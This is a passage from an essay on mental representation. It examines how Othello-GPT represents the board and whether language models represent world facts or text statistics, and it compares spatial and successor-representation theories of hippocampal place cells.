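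Other rules determine legal moves from the board. Lin and colleagues define a *board pattern* as an empty square, then a straight line of one or more opposing discs, then one of the player's own discs. They counted 1,036 such patterns and looked for neurons that are active exactly when one of a particular group of patterns is present. They scored each match by F1, which combines the share of a neuron's activations that are correct with the share of relevant positions in which it is active. They found 610 neurons with scores above 0.99, each associated with a single move. Neurons of this kind in the fifth to seventh of the network's eight layers covered 75.2% of the patterns, and coverage rose to 90.6% under a looser test.

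These percentages may understate the share of usable patterns that the neurons cover. Counting every straight line on an 8 by 8 board gives 1,036 patterns only if we include 76 that start from the four central squares, where no one can ever move. Excluding those leaves 960. If the neurons cover none of the 76, the shares rise to about 81% and 98%.

Switching off a pattern neuron in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the associated move by an average of only 1.5%. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons seem to suppress moves that would otherwise get too much probability.

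*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extended this work by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation by checking up to four conditions in sequence, such as whether c4 is "yours" or whether the last move flipped d4. In the sixth layer, trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately.

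They then switched off all the neurons that their trees linked to one line leading to a square. Excluding squares near the centre, the probability of a move on that square fell by an average of 0.062 when only that line made the move legal, and by 0.031 when only a different line did. The probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases in the first group and 0.76% in the second. The rules therefore affect the predictions as their descriptions imply, but in most cases the network could still predict the move without them. The paper attributes this remaining ability to unidentified mechanisms, and cites separate work on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next without following such local rules.

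### Do the rules add up to a board?

A comment on the post by Lin and colleagues gives a reason not to treat a board and a bag of rules as competing explanations. A short program that finds legal moves runs as a long series of local checks, which might look unrelated if a machine performed them all at once. The 1,036 patterns also have a short description, since they are all instances of the rule for flipping discs. But that rule is part of the game, and the network might still have learned each pattern separately.

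Another comment explains why a transformer would need local rules even if it did represent the board. A layer can't use the board it completes for one move to compute the board for the next, because information only travels upwards through the layers. The network therefore has to work from partly finished information about earlier moves. Approximate rules that correct one another are a reasonable way to do this, so finding them does not show that the network fails to represent the board.

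A better test is whether different rules use the same record. A network could have neurons for every pattern, each working out the discs on its own line directly from the list of moves, and still have no record of d4 that a researcher could edit to affect several moves at once. In Othello-GPT, editing the record of one square usually corrects the predictions along every line through it. This suggests that the rules share a record with a place for each square, which is most of what people mean by a board. Lee and colleagues add that the directions for different squares have a common structure, which we would not expect from 64 unrelated detectors.

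*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* offers more evidence that the network stores the board only once. A linear probe read the contents of squares with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the directions it used and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, which they take to show that the network has no second copy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because answering "empty" every time would be right for about half the squares over a whole game. A score of 33% may therefore mean that the second probe trained badly or that the researchers balanced the three labels.

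The four views treat this record differently. On the structural view, isomorphism with the board would require a different state for every board, which the network doesn't achieve because it makes errors on less important squares and late positions. The states don't exactly fit the next-token partition either, because they preserve distinctions that the partition leaves out. Homomorphism would again let the same states match both targets. If defenders accept approximate matches, they need something besides structure to decide how many errors the states can contain and still count as a board.

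Shea's theory can say that the network represents the board at one stage and the legal moves at the next, and the findings of Rofin and colleagues strengthen this answer. In pre-caching, the record of discs that don't affect the next move contributes to later successes, which is the kind of history Shea requires. Circuit sharing is less clear, because the record at this move may be a by-product of weights that are useful at other moves. A defender could reply that the same direction stands for d3 throughout the game, so its usefulness at other moves helps determine its content.

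On the computational view, what matters is which differences the later layers can detect. To predict White's reply to d3, the only information the network needs about that square is that it is not "mine", since only a white disc there would change the legal moves. It could merge "yours" and "empty". In other positions, the rules have to distinguish all three labels, because every board pattern includes each of them. The target of the whole record can therefore be the contents of the squares, even though each prediction uses only part of the record. Late in the game, the target may be only part of the board, since some predictions seem to come from simpler checks and some squares are no longer readable.

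On Egan's account, "legal moves" is enough to explain why the network's predictions are usually correct, while "the board" helps to explain why it learned the majority-colour task so well. But neither "only the legal moves" nor "a complete and accurate board at every move" fits the evidence. The coarse-content view could allow the same state to represent both the board and the legal moves. A record that left out d3 after the first move would then be neither correct nor mistaken. This view is less convincing here than it was for the frog, because the board and the legal moves distinguish between positions differently, so further experiments on discs that don't affect the next move could rule out one of them.

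## Language models: the world, or the statistics of text about it

Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves, so patterns in those lists must explain every match between its internal states and the board. Language models depend on text in the same way, but text about the world has fewer strict rules than a game and many more patterns that a model could use. Othello is easier to study first because researchers can control exactly which lists they train a network on.

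### The missing quarter of the game tree

To find out whether their network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another on 20 million random games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.02% of cases, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on all four. If the 0.02% is an average over test games with every opening, the error rate on games with the withheld opening was at most about 0.08%, because the four openings are equally common.

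The network therefore wasn't looking up complete sequences. Such lookup was already unlikely, because there are about 25 million legal ways to play the first ten moves, more than the number of training games. Most ordinary test games also soon become new to the network, but withholding an opening from training makes test games that begin with it new from the first move.

But a new sequence can lead to a position that occurs in the training games. Suppose no training game opens with d3. The training games then can't include one that begins d3, c3, c4, but they may include one that begins c4, c3, d3, which produces the same board with the same player to move. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some test positions may occur in the training games. A network that had learned to ignore the order of certain tokens could treat the two sequences alike without keeping any record of the discs.

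The network could also pass the test by using rules that link a few tokens to a later legal move, since such rules could work with any opening. The editing experiments are still better evidence that the network uses a record of the board.

### Colours, places and dates

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, describe a thought experiment about learning from text alone. An octopus taps an undersea cable that two people on separate islands use to exchange messages, and it learns which signals usually follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies to one islander in the other's place. It might send a suitable answer to a message about coconuts, but Bender and Koller argue that it has no way to connect the signal with coconuts.

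Two studies found structure in language models that seems to go beyond word patterns. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave prompts containing colour terms to BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained on ordinary text. They compared the models' activations with CIELAB, a system that describes each colour by three coordinates.

They made the comparison in two ways. First, they checked whether colours that are close together in CIELAB also produce similar activations. For each pair of colours i and j, they calculated a distance d_M(i, j) between the model's activations and a distance d_C(i, j) between the colours, then measured how closely the two sets of distances agreed. Second, they fitted a linear map from the activations to the CIELAB coordinates. Williams reports that the match was modest but statistically significant. Neither method can distinguish the colour space from a rotated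 copy.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to estimate latitude, longitude and date from the activations that Llama-2 and Pythia models produced for the names of places and events. The probes could recover locations and times from some of the models' layers. Along the direction for time, the activations for events tended to fall in chronological order.

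Researchers still disagree about what follows from these results. Søgaard cites both studies in his argument that language models can refer to the world. Williams objects that such a match doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner think Othello-GPT clearly exploits a structural correspondence, but say the same claim about real language models is more controversial.

### A match with the world as a by-product

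Williams's by-product explanation could apply to the colour results, because a model that had learned only how people use colour words would match the colours too. Similarly, text about neighbouring cities is likely to mention the same countries, rivers and railways, so a model could acquire something like a map by learning which words occur together.

A simple calculation shows how large such a by-product could be. Let M stand for the distances in the model, T for distances based on word use, and C for distances between the colours, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. If the model is related to the colours only through word use, then in the simplest linear case

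r(M, C) = r(M, T) × r(T, C).

If the model had a correlation of 0.8 with the text and the text had a correlation of 0.5 with the colours (both values are invented), the model would have a correlation of 0.4 with the colours. This correlation could be statistically significant even though the colours add nothing to the explanation of the model's structure.

Researchers can measure what remains after they take word use into account. The partial correlation is

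(r(M, C) − r(M, T) r(T, C)) / √((1 − r(M, T)²)(1 − r(T, C)²)),

which is zero in this example. A clearly positive value would count against the by-product explanation, but would not refute it. A language model can learn much more complicated patterns than any simple table of which words occur together, so the remaining match might come from word patterns that T leaves out.

Søgaard thinks there is already evidence that structural matches explain success. He cites studies in which language models performed better on later tasks when their structure was closer to that of models for other languages or knowledge bases (organised collections of facts). However, a model that learns the patterns of text better should both perform better and match a knowledge base more closely. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which the text and the facts disagree.

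### If Poland moved its capital

Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly, and most people go on completing "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A language model that hasn't been retrained also answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

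The example shows that the two tasks have different standards of success, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at its answer. Even a model whose only task is to predict text might use a record of the actual capital. Williams gives the example of a model predicting text by someone who knows little geography. It could start from the true capital and then adjust its answer to match the writer's likely mistake.

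After the move to Kraków, such a model could misrepresent Poland's capital in an intermediate state and still make the best prediction about the text. Another model might predict "Warsaw" from patterns in the use of "Poland", with no intermediate state about the capital. The overall task isn't enough to determine which kind of model this is, as with the two imagined Othello networks, one of which relied on shortcuts.

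### Adjusting the geometry

Williams proposes an experiment to find out which correspondence a model uses. It needs pairs of words for which the facts and the text differ. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", though Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Choose a layer and measure how countries and cities are arranged in its activations.
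2. Adjust the arrangement so that it fits the true pairs of countries and capitals more closely.
3. In a separate run, adjust it to fit the patterns of word use instead.
4. Compare how much each adjustment improves the model's performance.

If the model relies on a record of the facts, there should be some layer where the adjustment towards the facts helps more than the adjustment towards word use, and where weakening the match with the facts does more harm than weakening the match with word use.

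The measure of performance depends on how the model was trained. For a model trained only to predict text, Williams would count how probable its answers are as text, not whether they are true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the relevant sentences in the training text name Canberra as Australia's capital and 20% name Sydney. A model that gives these cities probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average penalty of

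−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ 0.50.

If an adjustment makes the model assign 99% probability to Canberra and 1% to Sydney, the penalty rises to about 0.93. The model would give the true answer more often but do worse at the task it was trained for.

If the adjustment towards the facts did better than an adjustment towards simple co-occurrence, the result would rule out only a crude version of the text hypothesis. "Sydney" may occur near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, but most sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" presumably continue with "Canberra", and a model that had learned only the patterns of text could have learned this one. A better test would use common misconceptions or recently changed facts, where even the most relevant sentences tend to be wrong.

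A second approach, extending Williams's example of the poor geographer, is to test whether one record affects many predictions. If a model bases its predictions on a record of the true capital, editing that record should change what it predicts both a geography teacher and a confused tourist will write, though perhaps in different ways. If it has a separate shortcut for each kind of writer, editing one shortcut should not change the prediction for the other writer. The test resembles the Othello experiments in which an edit to one disc changed the legal moves along several lines. If both predictions changed, that would show that the model keeps a shared record, but not whether the record is about Australia or about what writers usually treat as true of Australia.

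### Moving cities on the internal map

The closest existing experiment is in *More than Correlation* (Chen et al., 2023), which trained probes to estimate the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. The researchers then pushed the activations along the directions the probes had found. When a prompt mentioned Tokyo, for example, they could move the activations closer to or further from the state that the probe associated with Tokyo's real coordinates.

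Chen and colleagues tested the models on prompts that named a city and asked for its country. Pushing the activations away from the correct coordinates made the answers much less accurate. Pushing them towards the correct coordinates produced a much smaller but still statistically significant improvement. They suggest this is because the models were already performing close to their limits.

The experiment goes further than a probe because it shows that the models' answers depend on activity along these directions. But the larger effect, the drop in performance, is less specific. Many kinds of disturbance can make a model perform worse, including those that put its activations into a state that ordinary text never produces. The small improvement is more informative because a disturbance is less likely to improve performance by accident.

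The first of Williams's two criticisms is that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the geographical facts, although both models had been trained only to predict text, without human feedback. He thinks they should have measured how probable the answers were as text. The choice of measure matters for the theory, but it may not have changed the result much, because "Japan" is both the true and the likely completion of a sentence about Tokyo's country, and the same goes for most large cities.

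His second, more serious criticism is that Chen and colleagues adjusted only the match with real geography, so they didn't test whether a match with word patterns would explain the models' performance better. Text about Tokyo contains many words associated with Japan. Pushing the activations away from Tokyo's coordinates may also push them away from those associations, and the second change could be what damages the answer.

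Neighbouring cities in different countries could help test whether a model works out a city's country from its coordinates or from words associated with each country. Detroit, in the United States, and Windsor, in Canada, face each other across a river. If the model uses coordinates, shifting its representation of Detroit's coordinates just across the border should change its answer from the United States to Canada. If it uses word associations, that shift should have little effect, but a shift towards Canadian associations should change the answer even if the coordinates stay the same. Researchers would need to make the two shifts equal in size and check that each left the other property nearly unchanged.

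### Whether predicting text can select for facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next token, from any *ultimate* functions it serves by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They argue that training on text alone can sometimes produce ultimate functions.

One argument that language models represent the world is based on efficiency. People can express the same fact in a huge number of sentences, so a model needs far fewer parameters to store the fact once than to memorise them all. Predicting text well is also equivalent to compressing it. An ideal code uses −log₂ q bits for a token to which the model gives probability q, so a model with a lower average loss can encode the same text in fewer bits. According to this argument, the most efficient way to compress text about a structured domain is to track the causes that produced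 it. The main example is Othello-GPT, because the position of the discs determines which moves can appear next.

The relevant cause is less clear in ordinary text. Poland's capital influences what people write only through what they believe or have read. If the capital moved to Kraków but writers still believed it was Warsaw, their beliefs would predict the text better than the actual capital would. Shea's theory requires the match to explain success directly, and the match with writers' beliefs seems to explain the model's predictions more directly than the match with the capital does.

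A defender could reply that one fact explains why thousands of writers agree, whereas their beliefs are thousands of separate states. This is a good reason to include the fact when explaining the text's patterns. But writers may also agree because they all read the same outdated encyclopedia, and tracking their agreement would help the model just as much whether or not they were right.

Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to give a model states about the world only in certain domains, because most text is about open-ended subjects that lack the fixed pieces and exact rules of games.

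### Training on human judgements

They are more confident about chatbots, because developers train these models further after they have learned to predict text. In *preference tuning*, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, often using criteria that include factual accuracy. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these choices to train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well on those predictions.

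Another method, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the second network. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to an answer y, and let π₀(y) be the probability before this stage of training. Each answer has a score

s(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where β is a positive constant that affects how far the model moves from its original behaviour. If judges prefer answer A to answer B, the penalty is

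−log σ(s(A) − s(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training on judges' preferences makes the answer they chose more likely and the answer they rejected less likely, relative to the original model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when judges choose the more accurate answer, this process selects internal states because they carry information about the world. Those states can then have the function of tracking facts, even if the model still makes mistakes.

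Williams largely agrees that human feedback changes the task, because it can penalise an answer for being false. But he doesn't conclude that every model trained this way represents the world. He would repeat his experiment on such a model and measure whether each adjustment makes its answers more accurate. With this different standard of success, he could reach a different conclusion about which correspondence the model exploits.

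The facts affect the penalty only through the judges' choices, which raises a difficulty like the one about writers. The table shows how different standards would treat the two answers after Poland moved its capital.

| Standard of success | "Warsaw" | "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|
| What most people still write | Succeeds | Fails |
| What judges prefer before they hear the news | Succeeds | Fails |
| What judges prefer after they hear the news | Fails | Succeeds |
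| What is true | Fails | Succeeds |

If a fact has changed and the judges haven't heard, their feedback would reward the same outdated answer as the text does. One could therefore argue that training selects for what judges believe rather than what is true. This objection is weaker when judges check the facts before choosing, because their choices then change when the facts do. Whether human feedback connects a model to the world may depend on how carefully the judges work, and could differ between subjects.

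Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss Grindrod's objection that fine-tuning is relatively marginal. The amount of training alone can't show whether the objection succeeds, because even a short period of feedback could change what an existing state does. But feedback could also leave the state unchanged and affect only how later layers turn it into an answer. Comparing the same states before and after preference tuning would help show which happened.

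Søgaard objects to making content depend on preference tuning. Suppose a model already gives such good answers that preference tuning leaves every parameter unchanged. The tuned model and the original are identical, yet he thinks the view implies that only the tuned one refers to the world. If people then copied both models many times, some of the identical copies would refer to the world and others wouldn't, which he finds absurd.

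A defender can answer part of this objection by saying that feedback selects nothing if it changes nothing, so neither model would gain new content from the tuning. But two models could reach the same parameters by different routes, one through human feedback and one through text alone. A historical theory may give their states different contents, as it does for a person and Swampman. This part of the objection therefore applies to historical theories in general, not just to their use for chatbots.

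In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeat that a state can have content without the system having a mind or understanding language. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how a chatbot then differs from a simple automatic controller, since engineers also adjust a controller's internal states until it behaves successfully. One possible answer is that the controller may also represent something, such as the temperature it regulates. That would make representation common and fairly easy to achieve, which some people will see as a reason to doubt the theory. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of connection with the world matters, but thinks the problem of how language models could have it is still unsolved.

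Adding pictures to the training data would not automatically make a model's states represent the world. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, can succeed by tracking features of the images and captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have the function of representing the things in the images. They make a similar point about SayCan, in which a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot. The language model gets no further training from the robot's successes and failures, so controlling the robot does not change the function of the model's states.

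Newer robot systems are better candidates for representing the world itself. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on images, language and records of actions. Their training can favour an internal state because it helps the robot act successfully on an object, and the object's real position affects that success regardless of what anyone has written about it.

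They also suggest that a model's states may not correspond to human concepts. A state might track a mixture of the real capital, the city that most writers name and the answer that judges prefer, because these nearly always agree. The labels "Poland's capital" and "the city people call Poland's capital" would then both be too precise. Researchers could edit the state and test cases where the three disagree to find out whether it follows one of them consistently or different ones in different contexts.

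## Place cells: a map of space, or a map of expected futures

A language model encounters cities only in text, so its internal states might be only about what people write. That doubt doesn't arise for a rat, which succeeds or fails at finding food in a real place. But some cells in the rat's brain match both where it is and where it is likely to go next, so it is unclear which they represent. The two are hard to tell apart because an animal's next position is usually close to its present one.

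### Cells that fire in one place

In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in the rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, fire mainly when the animal is at a particular location. Neuroscientists call these neurons *place cells* and call the area where a cell fires its *place field*. Different cells have different fields, so a researcher who records enough cells can work out where the rat is.

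*Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (Robins, Aronowitz and Stolk, 2022) traces the idea that rats have maps to Edward Tolman, who argued in 1948 that rats must have a "cognitive map" because they could take shortcuts and learn routes through a maze without reward. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel turned this into a theory of the hippocampus in their 1978 book, *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. They meant "map" literally, as an innate system whose structure is spatial. They thought the left hippocampus in humans maps meanings, but only because it applies the same kind of system to different inputs.

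*Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2025), a researcher's account of his own career, describes two findings that support the spatial theory. In one experiment, O'Keefe and Andrew Speakman removed the cues that had oriented a rat in a cross-shaped maze. The place fields kept their arrangement, which matched the arm the rat then chose, so the cells weren't just responding to the sight of the cues. In the other, O'Keefe and Neil Burgess recorded from the same cells in four rectangular boxes. The fields looked like sums of responses to the distances of the surrounding walls. This led to a model in which place cells receive input from *boundary vector cells*, each of which responds to a wall at a certain distance and direction.

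A cell that fires at one location could be a simple detector, so philosophers who use place cells as an example of structural representation focus on relations among the cells. For Shea, the relation is the cells' tendency to fire together or in sequence, which corresponds to how close their fields are. When a rat pauses, its place cells can fire in sequences that match routes through the maze. If the brain uses these sequences to choose a route, it exploits the match between the two relations. William Bechtel uses the history of place cells to argue, much as Mace and Roskies do, that treating neural activity as representation guides research from the start.

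*Complementary Roles of Hippocampus and Medial Entorhinal Cortex in Episodic Memory* (2008) points out a gap in the spatial theory. Tolman's map was supposed to guide behaviour through expectations, including those about goals, but a cell's firing at the rat's present location doesn't show where the rat plans to go.

### The successor representation

In 2017, Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman proposed a rival theory that would fill this gap. In their theory, a place cell's firing rate reflects how often the animal can expect to visit a certain place from where it is now, with later visits counting for less. Peter Dayan had introduced this code, the *successor representation*, in 1993 for systems that learn from rewards.

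Let T be a table of transition probabilities, in which T(s, s′) is the probability that an animal at place s will be at s′ one step later. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and Tᵗ gives them for t steps. Let γ be a discount between 0 and 1, so that a visit t steps ahead counts for γᵗ. The expected number of discounted visits is then

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …,

where I is the identity matrix and counts the animal's present location. Multiplying both sides by γT gives

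γTM = γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + … = M − I.

Rearranging gives (I − γT)M = I, and so

M = (I − γT)⁻¹.

Each row of M gives the activity of all the cells when the animal is at one place. Each column gives one cell's activity at every place, which is that cell's place field.

Suppose three places, A, B and C, lie in a row, and γ is 0.5. One animal wanders at random, turning back at the ends. Let a, b and c be the values of cell B at the three places. From A or C, the animal always steps to B, so a = c = 0.5b. From B, it is equally likely to step either way, so

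b = 1 + 0.5 × (a + c)/2 = 1 + 0.25b,

which gives b ≈ 1.33 and a = c ≈ 0.67. A second animal always runs from A to B to C and then stays at C. It never returns to B from C, so c = 0, b = 1 and a = 0.5. The table gives the values for all three cells.

| Cell | Wanderer at A | Wanderer at B | Wanderer at C | Runner at A | Runner at B | Runner at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
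| B | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.17 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

In the wanderer, cell B is most active at B and equally active on either side, so its activity seems to represent distance from B. In the runner, the cell is active before the animal reaches B and inactive afterwards, even though A and C are equally far from B.

This code makes it easy to work out how good each place is. If R(s′) is the reward at place s′, the value of being at s is

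V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all places s′.

If the runner finds one unit of food at C, the values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 2. If the food moves to B, the same M immediately gives 0.5, 1 and 0. But if the food moves to A, the values become 1, 0 and 0. A seems unreachable from B, although they are adjacent, and the runner would have to change its behaviour and learn a new M. A map of distances would still show that A is nearby, the kind of knowledge an animal needs for Tolman's shortcuts.

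The whole set of fields also contains the transition probabilities, since anyone who knows γ can recover them:

T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ.

Expected visits and one-step transitions are therefore like colour and ownership in Othello, because either can be converted into the other with one extra fact. Space is different because the wanderer and the runner live in the same three places but have different tables. An experimenter can therefore test the two theories against each other by changing an animal's behaviour without changing its surroundings.

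### One-way tracks, barriers and rewards

Mayank Mehta, Michael Quirk and Matthew Wilson had already reported such a change in 2000. They recorded from rats that ran repeatedly in one direction along a narrow track. The place fields started out symmetrical but gradually extended backwards, against the direction of travel. A simulated animal that takes 90% of its steps to the right develops the same skew, for the same reason that the runner's cell B is active at A but not at C. Distances along the track are the same in both directions, so place fields that represented only distance should remain symmetrical.

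A spatial theorist can reply that learning has distorted the map. Drugs that block NMDA receptors, which neurons need for some kinds of learning, prevent the fields from expanding. When cells fire in a regular order, the connections from earlier to later cells may grow stronger, so the later cells fire too soon. But Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) note in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* that this kind of learning can also produce an approximate successor representation. We therefore can't tell from the mechanism whether the skewed field is an inaccurate record of the rat's position or an accurate record of its expected visits.

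The evidence from barriers is harder to interpret. In 2011, Alice Alvernhe, Etienne Save and Bruno Poucet put transparent barriers in a maze so rats had to detour to reach food. Fields near the barrier changed, while those further away mostly stayed the same. The successor representation predicts this because a blocked path mainly affects visits in the near future. But boundary vector cells should also respond to a new wall. The table compares four models of what determines a place cell's firing.

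| Change | Straight-line distance | Distance to walls | Length of the shortest path | Expected visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new wall blocks a route | No effect | Fields change | Fields change | Fields change |
| A door locks but looks the same | No effect | No effect | Fields change | Fields change |
| The animal starts running mostly one way | No effect | No effect | No effect | Fields change |

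Rewards affect expected visits because animals travel towards them and linger there. In 2001, Stig Hollup and colleagues recorded place cells in rats that swam in one direction around a ring-shaped pool to find a hidden platform. The section with the platform contained the most place-field centres, followed by the section just before it. A simulation of the successor representation produced extra activity near the platform and a similar backward shift. It also predicted larger fields near the platform, but the recorded fields were about the same size there as elsewhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that their theory is incomplete on this point.

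### Locking the doors

Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021) tested the second row of the table most directly, in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*. They built four identical boxes, each 60 cm square, and joined them with doors that rats could push open. A small lock at the top of each door could keep it shut in one or both directions. A locked door looked and felt the same as an unlocked one until a rat pushed it, so locking it changed the available routes without adding a wall.

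On each recording day, the five rats had two sessions with all the doors open, two with some locked, and a final session with all of them open again. In some sets of sessions, one door was locked in both directions, while in others all four doors opened in only one direction. During each session, a bell signalled which box would contain scattered food, and the rat searched there until another bell rang. The rats soon learned which doors were locked. They pushed those doors less within the first quarter of a session, and still avoided them somewhat after they were unlocked.

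The place cells did not show the same change. Duvelle and colleagues recorded 261 place cells in the sessions with one locked door and 161 in those with one-way doors. Within 25 cm of the doors, a cell's firing pattern was as similar before and after the locking as between two sessions with all the doors open. Only 13 of the 261 cells changed as expected for a response to the locked door, no more than had changed when every door stayed open. Of the 56 cells with a field near the locked door, three changed this way. The fields also did not change in size or in how far they extended through the doorways.

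These results count against the theory that CA1, the part of the hippocampus recorded in the study, explicitly represents which places connect. The hippocampus could still hold that information in another region or in the order in which cells fire. Duvelle and colleagues also suggest that effects of expected visits might appear when animals repeat the same routes.

The design has a further difficulty. Changes in a rat's speed and direction can alter place cell firing, so the researchers based most of their comparisons on periods when the rats were searching within a box. This makes behaviour comparable across sessions, but the successor representation depends on behaviour. If a rat rarely goes through a door while searching, locking the door hardly changes where it can expect to be in the next second. The measure of how far fields extended through doorways did include runs between boxes,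 and its lack of change is harder for the predictive theory to explain.

### Different horizons in different regions

Recent work has compared theories by how well they predict the activity of populations of cells. Lee, Keinath and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying representational structure in CA1 to benchmark theoretical models of cognitive mapping*, found that CA1 activity changed between environments in ways that were consistent across animals. The models that best predicted these changes used the distance and direction of nearby boundaries.

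That result seems to favour the spatial theory, but the two theories can be combined. *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation* (2020) describes a model that learns to predict the future activity of boundary vector cells instead of future visits to separate places. According to Bennett and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found that a successor model built on boundary responses fits CA1 better than one built on place cells. So the importance of boundaries doesn't rule out prediction, because an animal may predict which boundaries it will encounter.

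Bennett and colleagues looked for stronger evidence of prediction in the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus. They created 400 artificial place cells for each environment and trained a successor model on the cells' activity along the recorded path of a rat or mouse. Rodents tend to run along walls and pause in corners. The model learned these habits and developed cells that fired along walls or in several corners, as some cells in the subiculum do. In the recordings, 41.1% of subicular cells met the criterion for boundary cells, compared with 35.6% of the model's cells. In a square box, 7% of the recorded cells and 5% of the model's were corner cells.

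They then divided each box into nine squares and measured how similarly the cells fired in each pair of squares. The table shows how closely each model's pattern of similarities correlated with the brain's.

| Model | Subiculum | CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor model trained on real paths | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Successor model trained on random paths | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Place cells without prediction | 0.79 | 0.81 |

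The model trained on real paths was significantly better than the other two for the subiculum, but not significantly better than either for CA1. Fields near walls in the subiculum also shifted against the direction in which the animals mostly ran (a correlation of −0.22 in 147 cells), but the shift in CA1 was not significant (−0.11 in 105 cells). A rough comparison suggests the gap between these correlations could easily be due to chance, so the shifts are weak evidence that the regions differ.

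The best-fitting discounts differed more clearly. If each step lasts dt seconds, a discount of γ corresponds to a time horizon of

τ = −dt / ln γ.

Bennett and colleagues found that the most common best fit was γ = 0.9 in CA1 and γ = 0.995 in the subiculum, or about 1 second and 20 seconds with steps of a tenth of a second, though individual cells in both regions varied widely. In CA1, the model without prediction fitted about equally well, so the fit doesn't show that CA1 cells predict anything. As γ approaches zero, M approaches I, and each cell marks only the animal's present place. A rat exploring an open box moves about the width of one place field in one or two seconds, so a map with such a short horizon looks much like a map of the animal's present place.

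These horizons also help to explain why the locked doors had no visible effect, as a rough calculation that comes from neither paper shows. Treat the boxes on either side of a door as single places, and let p be the probability that the rat crosses in one step. A cell that stands for the far box has a value m when the rat is in the near box and n when it is in the far one. Then

m = γ[(1 − p)m + pn], and so m/n = γp / (1 − γ + γp).

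If the rat crosses once every 30 seconds on average, p is about 0.0033 for time steps of 0.1 seconds. With γ = 0.9, the cell's activity in the near box is only about 3% of its activity in the far one, so locking the door could remove very little activity. With γ = 0.995, it is about 40%. Fields close to a door should show a larger effect than this simple model allows. Even so, repeating the experiment of Duvelle and colleagues in the subiculum would be a much stronger test of the predictive theory.

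*The predictive structure of navigation determines mouse CA1 representational structure* (2024) is more favourable to prediction in CA1 itself. It tracked CA1 activity in mice as they repeatedly explored an environment with several compartments, starting when it was new to them. It concludes that the predictive structure of the mice's own movements determines how CA1 represents such an environment. Duvelle and colleagues' rats had already trained in the four boxes for 6 to 15 days before the recordings, and an established map may change less than one that is still forming.

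### Maps of birds, symbols and hidden states

Stachenfeld and colleagues also cite experiments in which people learned sequences instead of routes. In one, Anna Schapiro and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains while showing them abstract images. The order came from a random walk through a network of images grouped into clusters, with many links within each cluster and few between clusters. Images in the same cluster produced more similar activity in the hippocampus, as one would expect if each image's pattern reflected the images likely to follow it.

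In another experiment, Lorena Deuker and colleagues asked volunteers to move around a virtual city where teleporters connected some distant places and only long, winding paths connected some nearby ones. Hippocampal activity became more similar for objects that were close in space and for objects that were close in travel time. Each effect remained when the researchers controlled for the other. Spatial distance alone cannot explain the effect of travel time, while a successor representation depends on both. But brain scans measure blood flow across many neurons, so neither experiment shows what individual place cells do.

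One could take these results as evidence against a spatial map or as evidence that the map has wider uses. Robins and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a map could come to hold non-spatial information:

- The information may have a structure like that of space. In one experiment, people learned about birds that varied in neck height and leg length, which form the two axes of a "bird space". Brain scans showed a sixfold pattern that researchers associate with the brain's coding of physical space.
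- The map may contain abstractions from spatial information. Michael Hasselmo proposes that the hippocampus produces maps at several scales, the broadest of which place an event in its social or conceptual context.
- The map may stay spatial and have other information attached to it. People who memorise a list by imagining its items along a familiar walk use a map in this way.

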